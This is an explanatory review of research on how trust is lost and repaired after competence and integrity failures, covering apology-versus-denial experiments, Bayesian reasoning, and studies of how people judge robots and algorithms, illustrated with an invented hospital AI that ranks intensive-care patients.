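# How trust in AI systems recovers or collapses after ethically contested decisions

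## What trust is, and what it means to lose and repair it

Trust repair is the effort to restore trust after something has damaged it. Management scholars and psychologists first studied it between people, mostly at work, and researchers who study robots, chatbots and other automated systems later took up their ideas. Most experiments with machines deal with ordinary malfunctions, such as a robot picking up the wrong box or a chatbot giving investment advice that loses money. A smaller, newer group of researchers studies systems that work as their makers intended but do something people judge morally wrong. Trust may fall differently after a moral wrong than after a mistake, and an apology that restores trust after a mistake may do nothing after a moral wrong.

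Researchers have used the word "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention and an act, which is one reason their results can seem to conflict.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

An invented example helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose that a hospital has more critically ill patients than intensive-care beds, and that it buys an AI system to rank them by priority. A doctor sees the ranking and decides what to do with it. (The hospital, the system and everything that goes wrong with it below are made up.)

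*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person who trusts. The doctor trusts the system if she is willing to let a patient's treatment depend on a ranking she has no time to check, because she expects the ranking to be sound. She takes a risk only when she acts on that willingness. In the model, a person weighs her trust against the risk she sees and acts only if the trust is greater. So with the same level of trust, the doctor might follow the ranking for a patient who would probably recover on an ordinary ward and overrule it for one who would die there.

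Reliance is acting on a system's output, and a person can do that with or without trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. They treat trust as a subjective perception and reliance as observable behaviour, and warn that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people accept good advice and reject bad. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, describes students who thought AI was terrible at mathematics but used it anyway, because at two in the morning they had no other help. A doctor whose hospital obliges her to follow the ranking is in a similar position. Mayer and colleagues had noted that people cooperate with those they distrust when they lack alternatives, or when somebody else will punish a betrayal. The patient has even less choice than the doctor, since she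 is vulnerable to the ranking and nobody has asked whether she is willing to be. A hospital therefore could not take steady use of the system after a scandal as proof that trust had recovered.

Trustworthiness means the qualities that would justify trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that shaped much of the later work on trust in machines, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew kept trusting the system after it had stopped being trustworthy. Whether restoring trust does any good depends on how well trust matches trustworthiness, which researchers call calibration.

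Lee and See also describe how trust turns into action. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues treat it as an intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that the two groups disagree largely about labels. What Lee and See call trust is close to what Mayer and colleagues call perceived trustworthiness, and the willingness to be vulnerable comes from weighing that perception against the perceived risk. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who says that her navigation system finds the best route at rush hour but then takes her usual road.

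*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) makes the most useful distinction for studying repair. It separates trusting beliefs, such as the belief that someone is competent or honest, from trusting intentions, which are the willingness to be vulnerable to that person. In the experiments, people watched a video of a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. They rated her competence and integrity, which measured their beliefs, and answered questions about whether to hire her and which duties to give her, which measured their intentions. Nobody hired her, so the experiments contain no trusting behaviour. The same is true of many later studies in which people fill in a questionnaire about a robot.

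### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three beliefs about the other party. Perceived ability is the belief that the other party has the skills for the task. Skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another, so a system that predicts kidney failure well may be poor at judging strokes. Perceived benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts it, aside from any profit motive. Their main example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague without being required to or rewarded for it.

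Perceived integrity is the belief that another party follows principles the trusting person finds acceptable. For AI systems that make moral choices, the acceptability of those principles matters most. Consistency alone is not enough. A boss who always punishes employees for reporting bad news is predictable, but sensible employees won't trust him with it. Perceived integrity also depends on who is judging, since two people can agree about which principle a party follows but disagree about whether it is acceptable.

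The three beliefs can change independently, and serious doubt about any of them can undermine trust. But people do not weigh these doubts equally. In relationships between people, a single dishonest act tends to count for more than a clumsy one.

For automation, Lee and See replaced ability with performance, meaning what the system does and how reliably it serves the operator's goals. They replaced integrity with process, meaning how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. They replaced benevolence with purpose, meaning why designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended.

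The first of these pairs fits well, but the others fit more loosely. An algorithm can be easy to understand and well suited to its task and still rest on a principle that a patient rejects, so a good score on process does not establish integrity. Purpose concerns the people who designed the machine more than the machine itself. Many experimenters now apply the human terms to machines anyway. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues do so in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), while granting that the idea of robot intent is debatable and that a robot's apparent intentions are really those of its developers. Experiments can test whether people see integrity in a machine at all.

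### Errors, wrongs and contested decisions

The hospital's system can now fail in three ways.

In case A, the system misreads a laboratory value and ranks a very sick patient too low. The makers, the doctors and the family would all agree that the ranking was wrong, because it missed the standard the system was supposed to meet. This is a competence failure if people attribute the harm to a lack of skill, knowledge or capacity, as they probably would here.

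In case B, the system ranks patients by expected years of life, and an older patient loses a bed to a younger one even though nothing has malfunctioned. People who think scarce beds should save as many years of life as possible will defend the ranking, while those who think each patient has an equal claim regardless of age will call it unjust. A contested decision is one like this, which some reasonable people judge wrong and others defend. By Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity, the same ranking can ruin one doctor's belief in the system's integrity and leave another's intact.

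In case C, somebody has secretly set the system to favour profitable patients. This is plainly wrong, and it is an integrity failure if people attribute the harm to bad principles or dishonesty. Mayer and colleagues discuss almost the same situation, saying that a party devoted to profit at all costs would not count as high in integrity unless the trusting person accepted that principle. The system may be technically excellent, reading every laboratory value correctly and sorting patients exactly as instructed.

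The line between B and C is not perfectly sharp. If the hospital hid the rule about years of life, patients and their families could fairly complain of deceit as well as injustice, and the case would begin to resemble C.

Researchers have paid too little attention to contested decisions. Kox and colleagues complain that the few experiments that study something other than malfunction have often used robots that act selfishly, pursue money or break promises, although real robots are not greedy. They expect trade-offs to be the common case, as with a security robot that makes a car park safer but intrudes on the privacy of everyone who walks through. A person may distrust the robot for this intrusion even if it never makes a mistake.

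In A, B and C, the family at first sees only that the patient has no bed. They learn later, from an explanation, a leak or an investigation, whether to blame bad data, a rule or greed. The type of failure is therefore partly a judgement that people make about what caused the harm, and whoever supplies the explanation can influence that judgement.

### How researchers measure the loss and the repair

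Kim and colleagues define trust repair as activities meant to make a person's trusting beliefs and intentions more positive after she perceives a violation. A broader definition would add her behaviour. The violation need only be perceived, so an innocent party may also have trust to repair. Repair can be verbal or substantive. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, lists the usual verbal forms: an apology expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame or shifts it elsewhere, an explanation gives reasons, and a promise commits the speaker to do better. Substantive repair means taking action, such as paying compensation, correcting the system or submitting to outside checks.

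Experiments usually measure trust before a failure, after it, and again after an attempt at repair. Kox and colleagues sent 44 students on simulated military scouting missions behind a partner, either a robot or a human soldier, whose job was to detect explosives. The students rated the partner's trustworthiness on a questionnaire after the partner had steered them past one device, after another went off a few metres ahead of them, and after the partner had explained what happened. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating fell from 4.0 to 2.9, then rose to 3.2. The students had orders to stay close to the partner throughout, so the experiment could not show whether those who trusted the partner less would also have relied on it less.

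Other designs measure trust through behaviour. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) gave 132 students in China 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds and let them decide how many to hand to a chatbot to invest. A hidden research assistant typed the chatbot's replies from a script, and the researchers arranged losses in rounds four and six. They used the number of coins handed over as the behavioural measure, and the students also rated their trust from 0 to 10 after seeing each result. According to Mou and colleagues, most studies measure trust only once, often at the end of the session, which hides both the fall in trust and any recovery.

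Researchers can have good reasons to measure trust fewer times. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues measured it only after the applicant had apologised or denied the charge, because they feared that people who answered the same questions three times would guess what the experimenters wanted. They used a separate pilot group of 71 students to confirm that the accusation lowered trust.

A rise in trust after a repair attempt does not by itself show that the repair worked. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) gives a typical series from a construction task. Trust stood at 57.0 after a robot's failure and at 65.6 after it apologised and displayed a sad face, which the researchers describe as a repair of 44% of the loss. But trust can also rise without a repair, as the shock of the failure fades, the system works properly again, and people who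 gave unusually harsh ratings drift back towards their normal ones. Only a comparison group that goes through the same failure and receives no repair can show how much of the rise would have happened anyway. Kim and colleagues compared an apology with a denial, and Kox and colleagues compared different explanations, but neither design shows how any of these responses compares with no repair.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. Its 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to come and help. It said only "I'm busy" to 19 players, while the other 19 learned that it had to help someone out of the building first. The robot returned after 30 seconds in both groups, and the rest of the game was the same.

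| Average trust, scale of 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Players who got no explanation regained 1.95 points, about half of what they had lost, just by playing on with a robot that had resumed helping. So only about 1.2 of the 3.15 points gained in the lower row can be credited to the explanation. That estimate is uncertain, since the groups were small and "I'm busy" is curt enough to do harm by itself.

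The choice of measure also matters. On a 20-question trust scale that players completed before and after the game, the group with the explanation fell by 5.79 points and the group without it by 6.35. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, which Webb and colleagues take as further support for explanation. But the two falls differ by only 0.56 points, and a significant change in one group beside a non-significant change in the other does not show that the groups differ. The groups moved further apart on some single questions than on the total. For example, ratings of the robot's integrity rose among players who heard the explanation and fell among those who did not. The explanation also gave those players a fact in the robot's favour, that it had left them to get a bystander to safety. The other players never learned this and could have concluded that the robot had simply ignored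 them.

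## Competence failures and integrity failures between people

How a failure affects trust depends on what people think it reveals about whoever failed. Psychologists worked out the main idea about people long before anyone applied it to machines. A skilled colleague can have a bad day and still be considered skilled, but a colleague who steals from the till even once loses his reputation for honesty.

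The usual explanation comes from a 1979 model by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer, on which Kim and colleagues based their experiments. In the model, people assume that a trait restricts behaviour at only one end of the scale. They assume that someone with little skill cannot perform well however hard she tries, but that someone with great skill may perform well or badly, depending on her effort and the difficulty of the job. They therefore treat one excellent performance as strong evidence of skill, but one poor performance as only weak evidence of its absence.

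People weigh evidence about honesty in the opposite way from evidence about competence. They assume that an honest person never cheats, but that a dishonest person cheats when it pays and behaves well when it doesn't or when somebody is watching. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character but infer very little from one honest act. Kim and colleagues give the example that a player who hits one home run is considered a home-run hitter even if he strikes out afterwards, and a person who embezzles once is considered an embezzler even if she steals nothing more for years.

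### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, gives a sense of how large this difference can be. Suppose that a manager is 90% confident that her accountant is competent and 90% confident that he is honest. She thinks that an honest accountant does something dishonest on 1% of occasions and a dishonest one on 20%. She also thinks that a competent accountant makes an error in 10% of jobs and an incompetent one in 30%. (All these numbers are invented.) Her confidence after a single failure of each kind is:

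- honest, after one dishonest act: (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.009 / 0.029, or about 31%
- competent, after one error: (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.12, or 75%

The recovery is easier to follow in odds, where 90% confidence is 9 to 1. A dishonest accountant is 20 times as likely as an honest one to act dishonestly, so one dishonest act divides the odds by 20, to 0.45 to 1. Each honest act afterwards multiplies them by only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, because dishonest accountants also behave honestly four times in five. The manager needs 15 honest acts to get back above 90%. The error divides the odds by only 3, and each success then multiplies them by 0.90/0.70, or about 1.29, so five successes are enough.

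One honest act and one routine success restore nearly the same amount of trust here. Trust in the accountant's honesty takes longer to return almost entirely because it fell much further.

The gap would be wider in other situations. If competent accountants complete a very difficult job 30% of the time and incompetent ones 2% of the time, one success would raise the manager's confidence that an accountant is competent from 75% to about 98%. Accountants have few such chances to prove their honesty. If auditors check every tax return, even a dishonest accountant may cheat only 2% of the time, so the manager would need to see almost 300 honest returns before she was 90% confident in the accountant's honesty again.

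Often the manager will not be sure that the failure happened. Suppose she has only heard a rumour. An apology confirms it and leaves her at 75% for competence or 31% for honesty. A denial that persuades her the rumour is as likely to be false as true brings her halfway back to 90%, to a little over 80% for competence or about 60% for honesty. Denial therefore leaves her only 7 or 8 points higher than an apology if the charge is error, but roughly 30 points higher if the charge is dishonesty.

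An apology carries a promise to do better. Kim and colleagues expected people to take that promise seriously after an error, since a competent person can make one mistake and then perform well, but to give it little weight after a dishonest act. They therefore predicted that an apology would repair trust better than a denial after a competence failure, and that a denial would work better after an integrity failure.

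### The tax accountant

They tested the prediction with their filmed job interview, a design that researchers later adapted for robots. In the first experiment, 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant, and each watched one of four versions of the film. In every version, the recruiter told the candidate that people at her last firm had reported her for filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and the other half that she had done it on purpose. The recruiter had no proof. In some versions, the candidate accepted responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again. In the others, she denied the charge, blamed office politics and said the firm had nothing to worry about.

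Students judged a job candidate accused of cheating more favorably when she denied it than when she apologized. They rated her integrity at 4.39 on a scale of 1 to 7 after a denial and at 2.73 after an apology. After a denial, they were also more willing to hire her and would have given her work with more responsibility.

A candidate accused of ignorance did better if she apologised, but the benefit was narrower. Her integrity rating was 5.32 after an apology and 4.27 after a denial. The students' willingness to hire her differed much less, at 4.56 and 4.22, and they would have given her exactly the same level of responsibility either way.

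Kim and colleagues tested for a statistical interaction, meaning that the better reply would depend on the accusation. They found one for perceived integrity, hiring and job responsibilities, but not for perceived competence or a general measure of willingness to take risks with the candidate.

The lack of an interaction for perceived competence is a problem for the theory. If apologies work after an error because people expect the offender to perform better next time, an apology should make her look more capable. Yet the students rated the competence of the candidate accused of ignorance almost the same when she apologised (4.56) as when she denied it (4.46). The apology improved their opinion of her honesty. A simpler explanation, that admitting a mistake is itself honest, fits these results at least as well. The interaction was also absent for perceived competence in the team's next experiment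 and in two more that the same four researchers published in 2007.

The pilot group rated the candidate just before and just after the accusation. The charge of ignorance damaged perceived competence almost exactly as much as the charge of cheating damaged perceived integrity, with drops of 2.96 and 2.97 points. This is a second complication, because if people discount a single error, competence should have fallen less. Ignorance of the tax rules is perhaps more damning for a senior tax accountant than an ordinary slip would be.

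Competence and integrity failures differ in how far trust recovers. Compared with the pilot ratings, perceived competence was about 1.9 points higher after an apology for ignorance, while perceived integrity was only 0.6 points higher after an apology for cheating and about 2.3 points higher after a denial of cheating. These comparisons are rough because different students supplied the ratings, but they suggest that an accusation alone does about equal damage in either case, and that confessing makes the damage last only when the accusation is of dishonesty.

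### When the truth comes out

In real scandals, people often learn later whether the accused was guilty. In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues showed the films to 444 students, then gave them a memo saying that an investigation by the State Board of Public Accountancy had found the candidate either guilty or innocent. The table compares the results with those of the first experiment, in which the students never learned the truth.

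| Accusation and reply | Integrity: truth unknown | Integrity: guilty | Integrity: innocent | Hiring: truth unknown | Hiring: guilty | Hiring: innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Cheating, apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Cheating, denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

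When results were averaged over guilty and innocent candidates, the original pattern held for every measure except perceived competence. Apology was still the better response to a charge of ignorance, and denial to a charge of cheating, although the averages conceal considerable variation.

A job candidate who had not known the rules and falsely denied it ended with an integrity rating of 2.62, as low as that of a candidate who had cheated on purpose. Her lie had turned a competence failure into an integrity failure. If she had apologised, her rating would have been 4.60 and she would have had a much better chance of getting the job.

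Students rated a candidate who really had cheated about equally honest whether she had denied it (2.72) or confessed (2.63). Under Bayes' rule, the lie should have lowered her rating. In the worked example, a second dishonest act would cut the manager's confidence from 31% to about 2%. The students' ratings could have gone lower, since the scale went down to 1. Kim and colleagues call this leniency irrational and warn that it gives guilty people a reason to lie.

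However, the students were less willing to hire the cheat who had lied by denying it (2.82) than the one who had confessed (4.07). Based on the hiring figures from both experiments, a guilty candidate who cared only about getting the job would gain by denying unless she thought the chance of exposure was above roughly 40%. That estimate is crude because it combines two groups of students and assumes that the first group's ratings show what happens when a lie goes undiscovered.

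Being found innocent only partly restored the integrity rating of a candidate who had apologised for cheating she never did. Her rating reached 3.39, compared with 5.30 for an innocent candidate who had denied cheating. Kim and colleagues suggest that raters saw the false confession itself as a lie.

### Shared blame and silence

People in trouble often apologise while putting some of the blame elsewhere, for instance by saying that somebody else supplied the wrong information. In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) showed 189 students a filmed interview with an accountant who had misfiled a return, and had her apologise either by taking the blame herself or by blaming something outside her control. The first apology regained more trust after a competence failure, and the second regained more after an integrity failure.

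The second result is surprising, because people are least inclined to believe an excuse from someone they suspect of dishonesty. Kim, Dirks and colleagues conclude that guilt for an integrity failure is so damaging that even a doubtful excuse may be worth offering.

Another option is to say nothing, as lawyers often advise. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) studied people who say they will neither confirm nor deny an accusation in *Silence Speaks Volumes*. From the asymmetry alone, one would expect this reply to fall between a confession and a denial. Against a charge of cheating, for example, it should work better than a confession and worse than a denial.

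Ferrin and colleagues expected silence to do no better than whichever of the other two replies was worse for the case, because of how people form beliefs. Descartes thought that we understand a claim before we decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that we accept a claim in the act of understanding it and reject it only afterwards, if we have the time and the motive. Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues supported Spinoza's view. If he was right, anyone who hears an accusation has already begun to believe it, and a refusal to comment gives them no reason to stop.

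In the first experiment, 102 graduate business students watched the tax accountant. When she was accused of cheating, they rated her integrity at 2.22 after an apology, 3.57 after a refusal to comment and 4.41 after a denial. Silence fell in the middle, which fits the simple asymmetry. But the students were barely more willing to hire her after silence (3.29) than after an apology (3.06), and much more willing after a denial (4.29), which fits Spinoza's account.

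In the second experiment, 241 students in Singapore watched news reports about a chief executive who had persuaded his employees to accept a 10% pay cut by promising to give up some preferred stock himself. They then read in a newspaper article that he had received the stock anyway, because his contract made it impossible to take back. In one version he had not known this when he made the promise, and in the other he had.

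When the charge was ignorance, the students rated an executive who refused to comment clearly lower on integrity (3.60) than one who apologised (4.70). The ratings for the three replies were much closer together when the charge was deceit. The students were as willing to take risks with an executive who refused to comment (2.82) as with one who denied everything (2.83), and less willing with one who apologised (2.39).

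Ferrin and colleagues conclude that silence is usually no better than the worse of apology and denial, and their pooled results support this. But for an executive accused of deceit, silence worked as well as a denial or only slightly worse. The students did not consider his silence especially improper, giving it a median legitimacy rating of 4.33 on a 7-point scale.

Denial also had a smaller advantage over apology in this setting. After a charge of dishonesty, its lead on perceived integrity was 2.19 points for the accountant and 0.54 for the executive. The newspaper described the legal obstacle in fair detail, which may have left less room for doubt, but this is a guess because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

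### Why other experiments disagree

Advice to companies tends to favour apology over denial. In most experiments on corporate crises, companies that apologised ended up with a better image than companies that denied responsibility. But most of these experiments used accidents, as Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) point out in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. An airline cannot deny that its plane has crashed, and the public is more likely to suspect poor maintenance than bad intent. If accidents count as competence failures, the success of apology is what Kim and colleagues would have predicted.

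A recent experiment can mislead in the same way, because the lapse it tested was a competence failure. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 employees in Switzerland an interview with a job candidate whose previous employer had accused her of a serious lapse. Her offence was sending a sensitive email to a whole department instead of to her supervisor, because she did not know how to make a distribution list. The employees trusted her more when she apologised than when she denied the accusation, by 5.34 to 4.58 on a 7-point scale. Maliqi and colleagues present the result as a replication of the earlier work.

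Maliqi and colleagues also tested whether the difference would last. After the interview, everyone learned that the candidate had helped to keep a local volleyball club going. The researchers had expected this news to do more for a candidate who had apologised. It did not, but the employees were still more willing to take risks with her (5.29 against 4.41).

Some of the disagreement concerns real integrity failures and is harder to explain away. The strength of the evidence may explain it, since a denial should fail when nobody can believe it. Fuoli and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the evidence against a company accused of corruption. When the evidence was weak, denial restored trust better than apology. When it was strong, they expected apology to work better, but denial did more to restore the company's perceived integrity and benevolence, and the two responses did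 equally well on perceived ability and people's intentions to trust. However, the study measured first reactions, before any court or regulator had settled the matter.

A formal finding of guilt matters more than strong evidence does. *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication* (Coombs, Holladay and Claeys, 2016) reports two experiments on misconduct by a company's managers. A company that denied responsibility and was later found responsible suffered more damage to its reputation and made people angrier. In the second experiment, a guilty company kept a better reputation if it had responded with positive action than if it had denied the charge or stayed silent. The experiments measured reputation and anger, which are related to trust but distinct from it. The results fit the hiring decisions in the second tax-accountant experiment, where a denial helped only until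 the Board ruled.

Credibility also matters, and it can favour either reply. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018) had 368 people judge an organisation that had responded to an ethical failure with an apology, an excuse or a refusal to accept blame. People found the apology more credible, which raised their trust, but it also led them to hold the organisation more responsible, which lowered their trust. The balance between these two effects could easily change from case to case, so the experiment doesn't establish that an apology is generally the better reply.

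Sincerity had a similar effect in *Denials and apologies*, which reports two experiments about a business partner, Peter, who goes back on an agreement. In both the United States and Brazil, a denial deflected blame much better than an apology when participants thought Peter was sincere, but only slightly better when they did not. Participants were also more willing to make peace with him after a denial than after an apology, with a larger gap in the United States (4.03 versus 3.18 on a 7-point scale) than in Brazil (5.00 versus 4.58).

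But Peter's two replies also gave different reasons for what he had done. In the American version, the Peter who denied fault said that a rival had hired away his best workers, while the Peter who apologised admitted that he had moved staff to a more attractive project. Bad luck is easier to forgive than a broken promise, so part of the apparent advantage of denial may come from the better excuse.

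How a denial is delivered can also decide whether it works. Bagdasarov, Connelly and Johnson (2019), in *Denial and Empathy*, asked 240 students to imagine confronting a boss who had done something dishonest. Denial had no overall advantage. When the student had lost a promotion because of the boss's dishonesty, students rated the boss's integrity at 1.31 out of 7 after a denial without sympathy and 1.87 after an apology without sympathy. The rating rose to 3.00 when the denial showed understanding of the student's anger, compared with 2.03 for a sympathetic apology. Bagdasarov and colleagues think the empathy made the denial seem sincere, and they warn that a guilty person could exploit this. Even 3.00 is a poor score, and the students had read about the dishonest act before the boss responded, so his guilt was less in doubt than the tax accountant's.

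Together, these experiments suggest that a denial of dishonesty works by maintaining doubt. It works well when the accusation rests on hearsay, can remain effective for a while against strong evidence, and backfires once a trusted authority confirms the charge. This interpretation also fits the Bayesian calculation, in which a denial offered the greatest benefit when a confession would have been most damaging. However, it does not explain why students who knew that the accountant had lied thought her no less honest than one who had confessed.

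Another weakness of many of the experiments is that nobody in them had really been wronged. Participants imagined being a manager or a business partner and then reported what they would feel or do. In *We Can't Go on Together with Suspicious Minds*, Reinders Folmer, De Cremer and colleagues ran two experiments comparing people who actually received a denial after a possible offence with people who only imagined receiving one. Those who received it were less suspicious and behaved more trustingly. Imagined scenarios may therefore underestimate how well denial works. This cannot explain why one imagined scenario favours denial and another does not, but it is a reason to treat the effect sizes with caution.

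The tax accountant could deny cheating because nobody knew whether she had done it, and everyone agreed that cheating would be wrong. In a contested decision, such as a hospital giving a bed to a younger patient because she has more years to live, people may agree on the facts but disagree about whether the choice was right. The hospital's natural reply is then a justification rather than an apology or a denial. It accepts that it made the choice and argues that the choice was right. *Denials and apologies* lists justification among the replies that still need testing. The asymmetry gives only limited guidance here, because admitting the act counts as evidence of bad character only to people who already think the act was wrong.

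## Whether people treat a machine's wrong as a failure of integrity

Many people would deny that a program for ranking patients can fail in integrity, since it has no principles and cannot lie the way an accountant can. A patient who loses a bed because of her age may still feel wronged, and how her trust recovers may depend on whom or what she blames. If people doubt the integrity of the system itself, their trust may return as slowly as it does after a person's dishonesty. If they see only a malfunction, a technical fix and a run of good results may be enough to restore trust. If they blame the hospital or the developer, they may remain distrustful even after a perfect fix.

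The three cases from the intensive-care example help to separate these possibilities. The table shows what people would come to doubt in each.

| How people judge | Case A: misread value | Case B: years of life | Case C: hidden profit setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they would judge a person | The system's competence | The system's integrity, if they reject the rule | The system's integrity |
| By the outcome | The system's competence | The system's competence, if they think the wrong patient got the bed | The system's competence |
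| By the people behind it | The developer's competence | The integrity of whoever chose the rule | The integrity of whoever changed the setting |

Every way of judging leads to doubts about competence in case A, so experiments on ordinary malfunctions can show little about which row is right. Failures like B and C are more informative, but fewer researchers have studied them.

### Judging a machine as one would a person

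People are willing to rate a robot lower on moral qualities. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), 24 people at the University of Southern Denmark interacted with a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Technical problems spoiled ten of the sessions. The remaining 14 people filled in a questionnaire that measured performance trust, which concerns what the robot can do, separately from moral trust, which concerns its character. After the robot violated their trust, moral trust fell by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.003). The change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07).

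Those two results come from only 14 people, so they do not show that moral trust fell further than performance trust. They do suggest that people found the moral questions meaningful, since otherwise their answers should not have changed.

Kox and colleagues ran a stronger test by having students scout behind either a robot or a human soldier. They found no difference between the partners, although they had expected people to forgive a human more readily for an error and a robot more readily for a harmful choice. After the partner explained that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger, students rated benevolence at 2.7 out of 5 for both partners, and integrity at 3.3 for the human and 3.1 for the robot.

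This result fits the top row of the table, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Only 22 students worked with each partner, and both partners were characters on a screen. The students rated the human as only slightly more human-like than the robot (2.7 versus 2.2 on a 5-point scale). By contrast, Kox and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people judged failures of ability more harshly in a robot and failures of integrity or benevolence more harshly in a human. People may therefore judge humans and robots by the same categories but weight those categories differently.

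However, a low integrity score does not always mean that people have seen an integrity failure. Zhang (2021), in *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, showed students at an American university videos of a robot healthcare assistant that was supposed to answer questions about a prescription, and collected 743 sets of ratings. In some videos the robot gave a relevant but wrong answer, in others it did something irrelevant, and in others it failed to respond. Zhang expected students to see all these technical failures as failures of competence.

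The students rated a robot that gave a wrong answer and did not try to repair trust lower on integrity than a robot that answered everything correctly. Zhang also compared the three types of failure, combining the videos with and without repair attempts. The type of failure made no reliable difference to trust based on competence, but trust based on integrity was lower after a wrong answer (4.35 on a 7-point scale) than after no answer (4.71). Zhang suggests that a partly correct answer is harder to catch, so students may have suspected the robot of deceiving them.

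The wording of the questionnaire offers a simpler explanation. One of its integrity items stated that the robot "sticks to its word", which people might say of any machine that works reliably. Ratings of competence and integrity were also correlated, at 0.64. In case A, a hospital might find that its system had lost points for integrity even though nobody thought it had bad principles. To learn whether people see a moral failing in a machine, researchers also need to ask them what they think caused the harm.

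### Judging a machine by its results

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, addressed the question of cause more directly. They gave 5,904 people in the United States short stories about accidents, biased hiring, surveillance and other matters. They randomly assigned readers to versions in which either a human or a machine took the same action. For many of the stories, readers rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the action was.

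The researchers used more than 27,000 responses to estimate how harm and intention combine to make an action seem wrong. They put each rating on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means extremely harmful, intentional or wrong. One version of their model gives these equations:

- for a human: wrongness = constant + 0.182 × harm − 0.163 × intention + 0.513 × harm × intention
- for a machine: wrongness = constant + 0.345 × harm − 0.168 × intention + 0.303 × harm × intention

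When an act seems wholly unintentional, the intention terms are zero, and harm counts almost twice as heavily against a machine as against a human (0.345 versus 0.182). When an act seems fully intentional, harm counts about equally against both (0.648 for machines versus 0.695 for humans). For an extremely harmful act, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.35 to the wrongness of a human's act but only about 0.14 to that of a machine's.

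Hidalgo and colleagues sum up their results by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They call this a simplification, and their equations show that intention still counts against a machine, though less than against a human. People also usually see less intention in a machine to begin with.

The equations need to be read with caution because readers' ratings of harm and intention also depended on whether the story was about a human or a machine, so the model cannot cleanly separate the effects of each. The researchers call their assumption "heroic" for this reason. They also measured moral wrongness rather than trust, and a person can consider an act only mildly wrong and still refuse to trust whoever or whatever did it.

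For case A, the results predict that people will have less sympathy for the system than for a tired doctor who misreads the same value. In stories where a tree fell in front of a car or a person jumped into the road, readers even attributed more intention to a self-driving car than to a human driver. Hidalgo and colleagues think people see a human's accident as misfortune but a machine's as an error.

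Case B resembles the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Tufts devised a version set in a coal mine, where either a repairman or a repair robot could sacrifice one miner to save four. People blamed the man for diverting the train and the robot for failing to. If people expect machines to save as many lives as possible, they may accept a ranking by years of life more easily from a program than from a doctor. But when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the coal mine experiment with 200 people, they found a slight difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant.

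Case C fits less well with the idea that people see a machine's moral wrong as a mere malfunction. The closest stories in the book are about discrimination in hiring and admissions. Readers judged a human more harshly than a machine for discriminating, but they still rated the machine's decision as seriously wrong.

People may judge machines more mildly than humans because they attribute different motives to them. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. For the first, they recruited 240 Americans to read about either a personnel specialist or an algorithm that rated job applications from one to five stars and discriminated against women. They based the story on a recruiting algorithm that Amazon had developed and scrapped. Across the studies, people were less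 outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, because they were less likely to attribute the algorithm's discrimination to prejudice.

Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found the opposite in four studies with 1,252 people. Participants thought sexism had motivated a discriminatory action more when an algorithm took it than when a human did. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict is not simply between rival teams. The conflicting results leave open whether people generally see less prejudice in an algorithm than in a human, so a hospital could not safely assume that its patients will.

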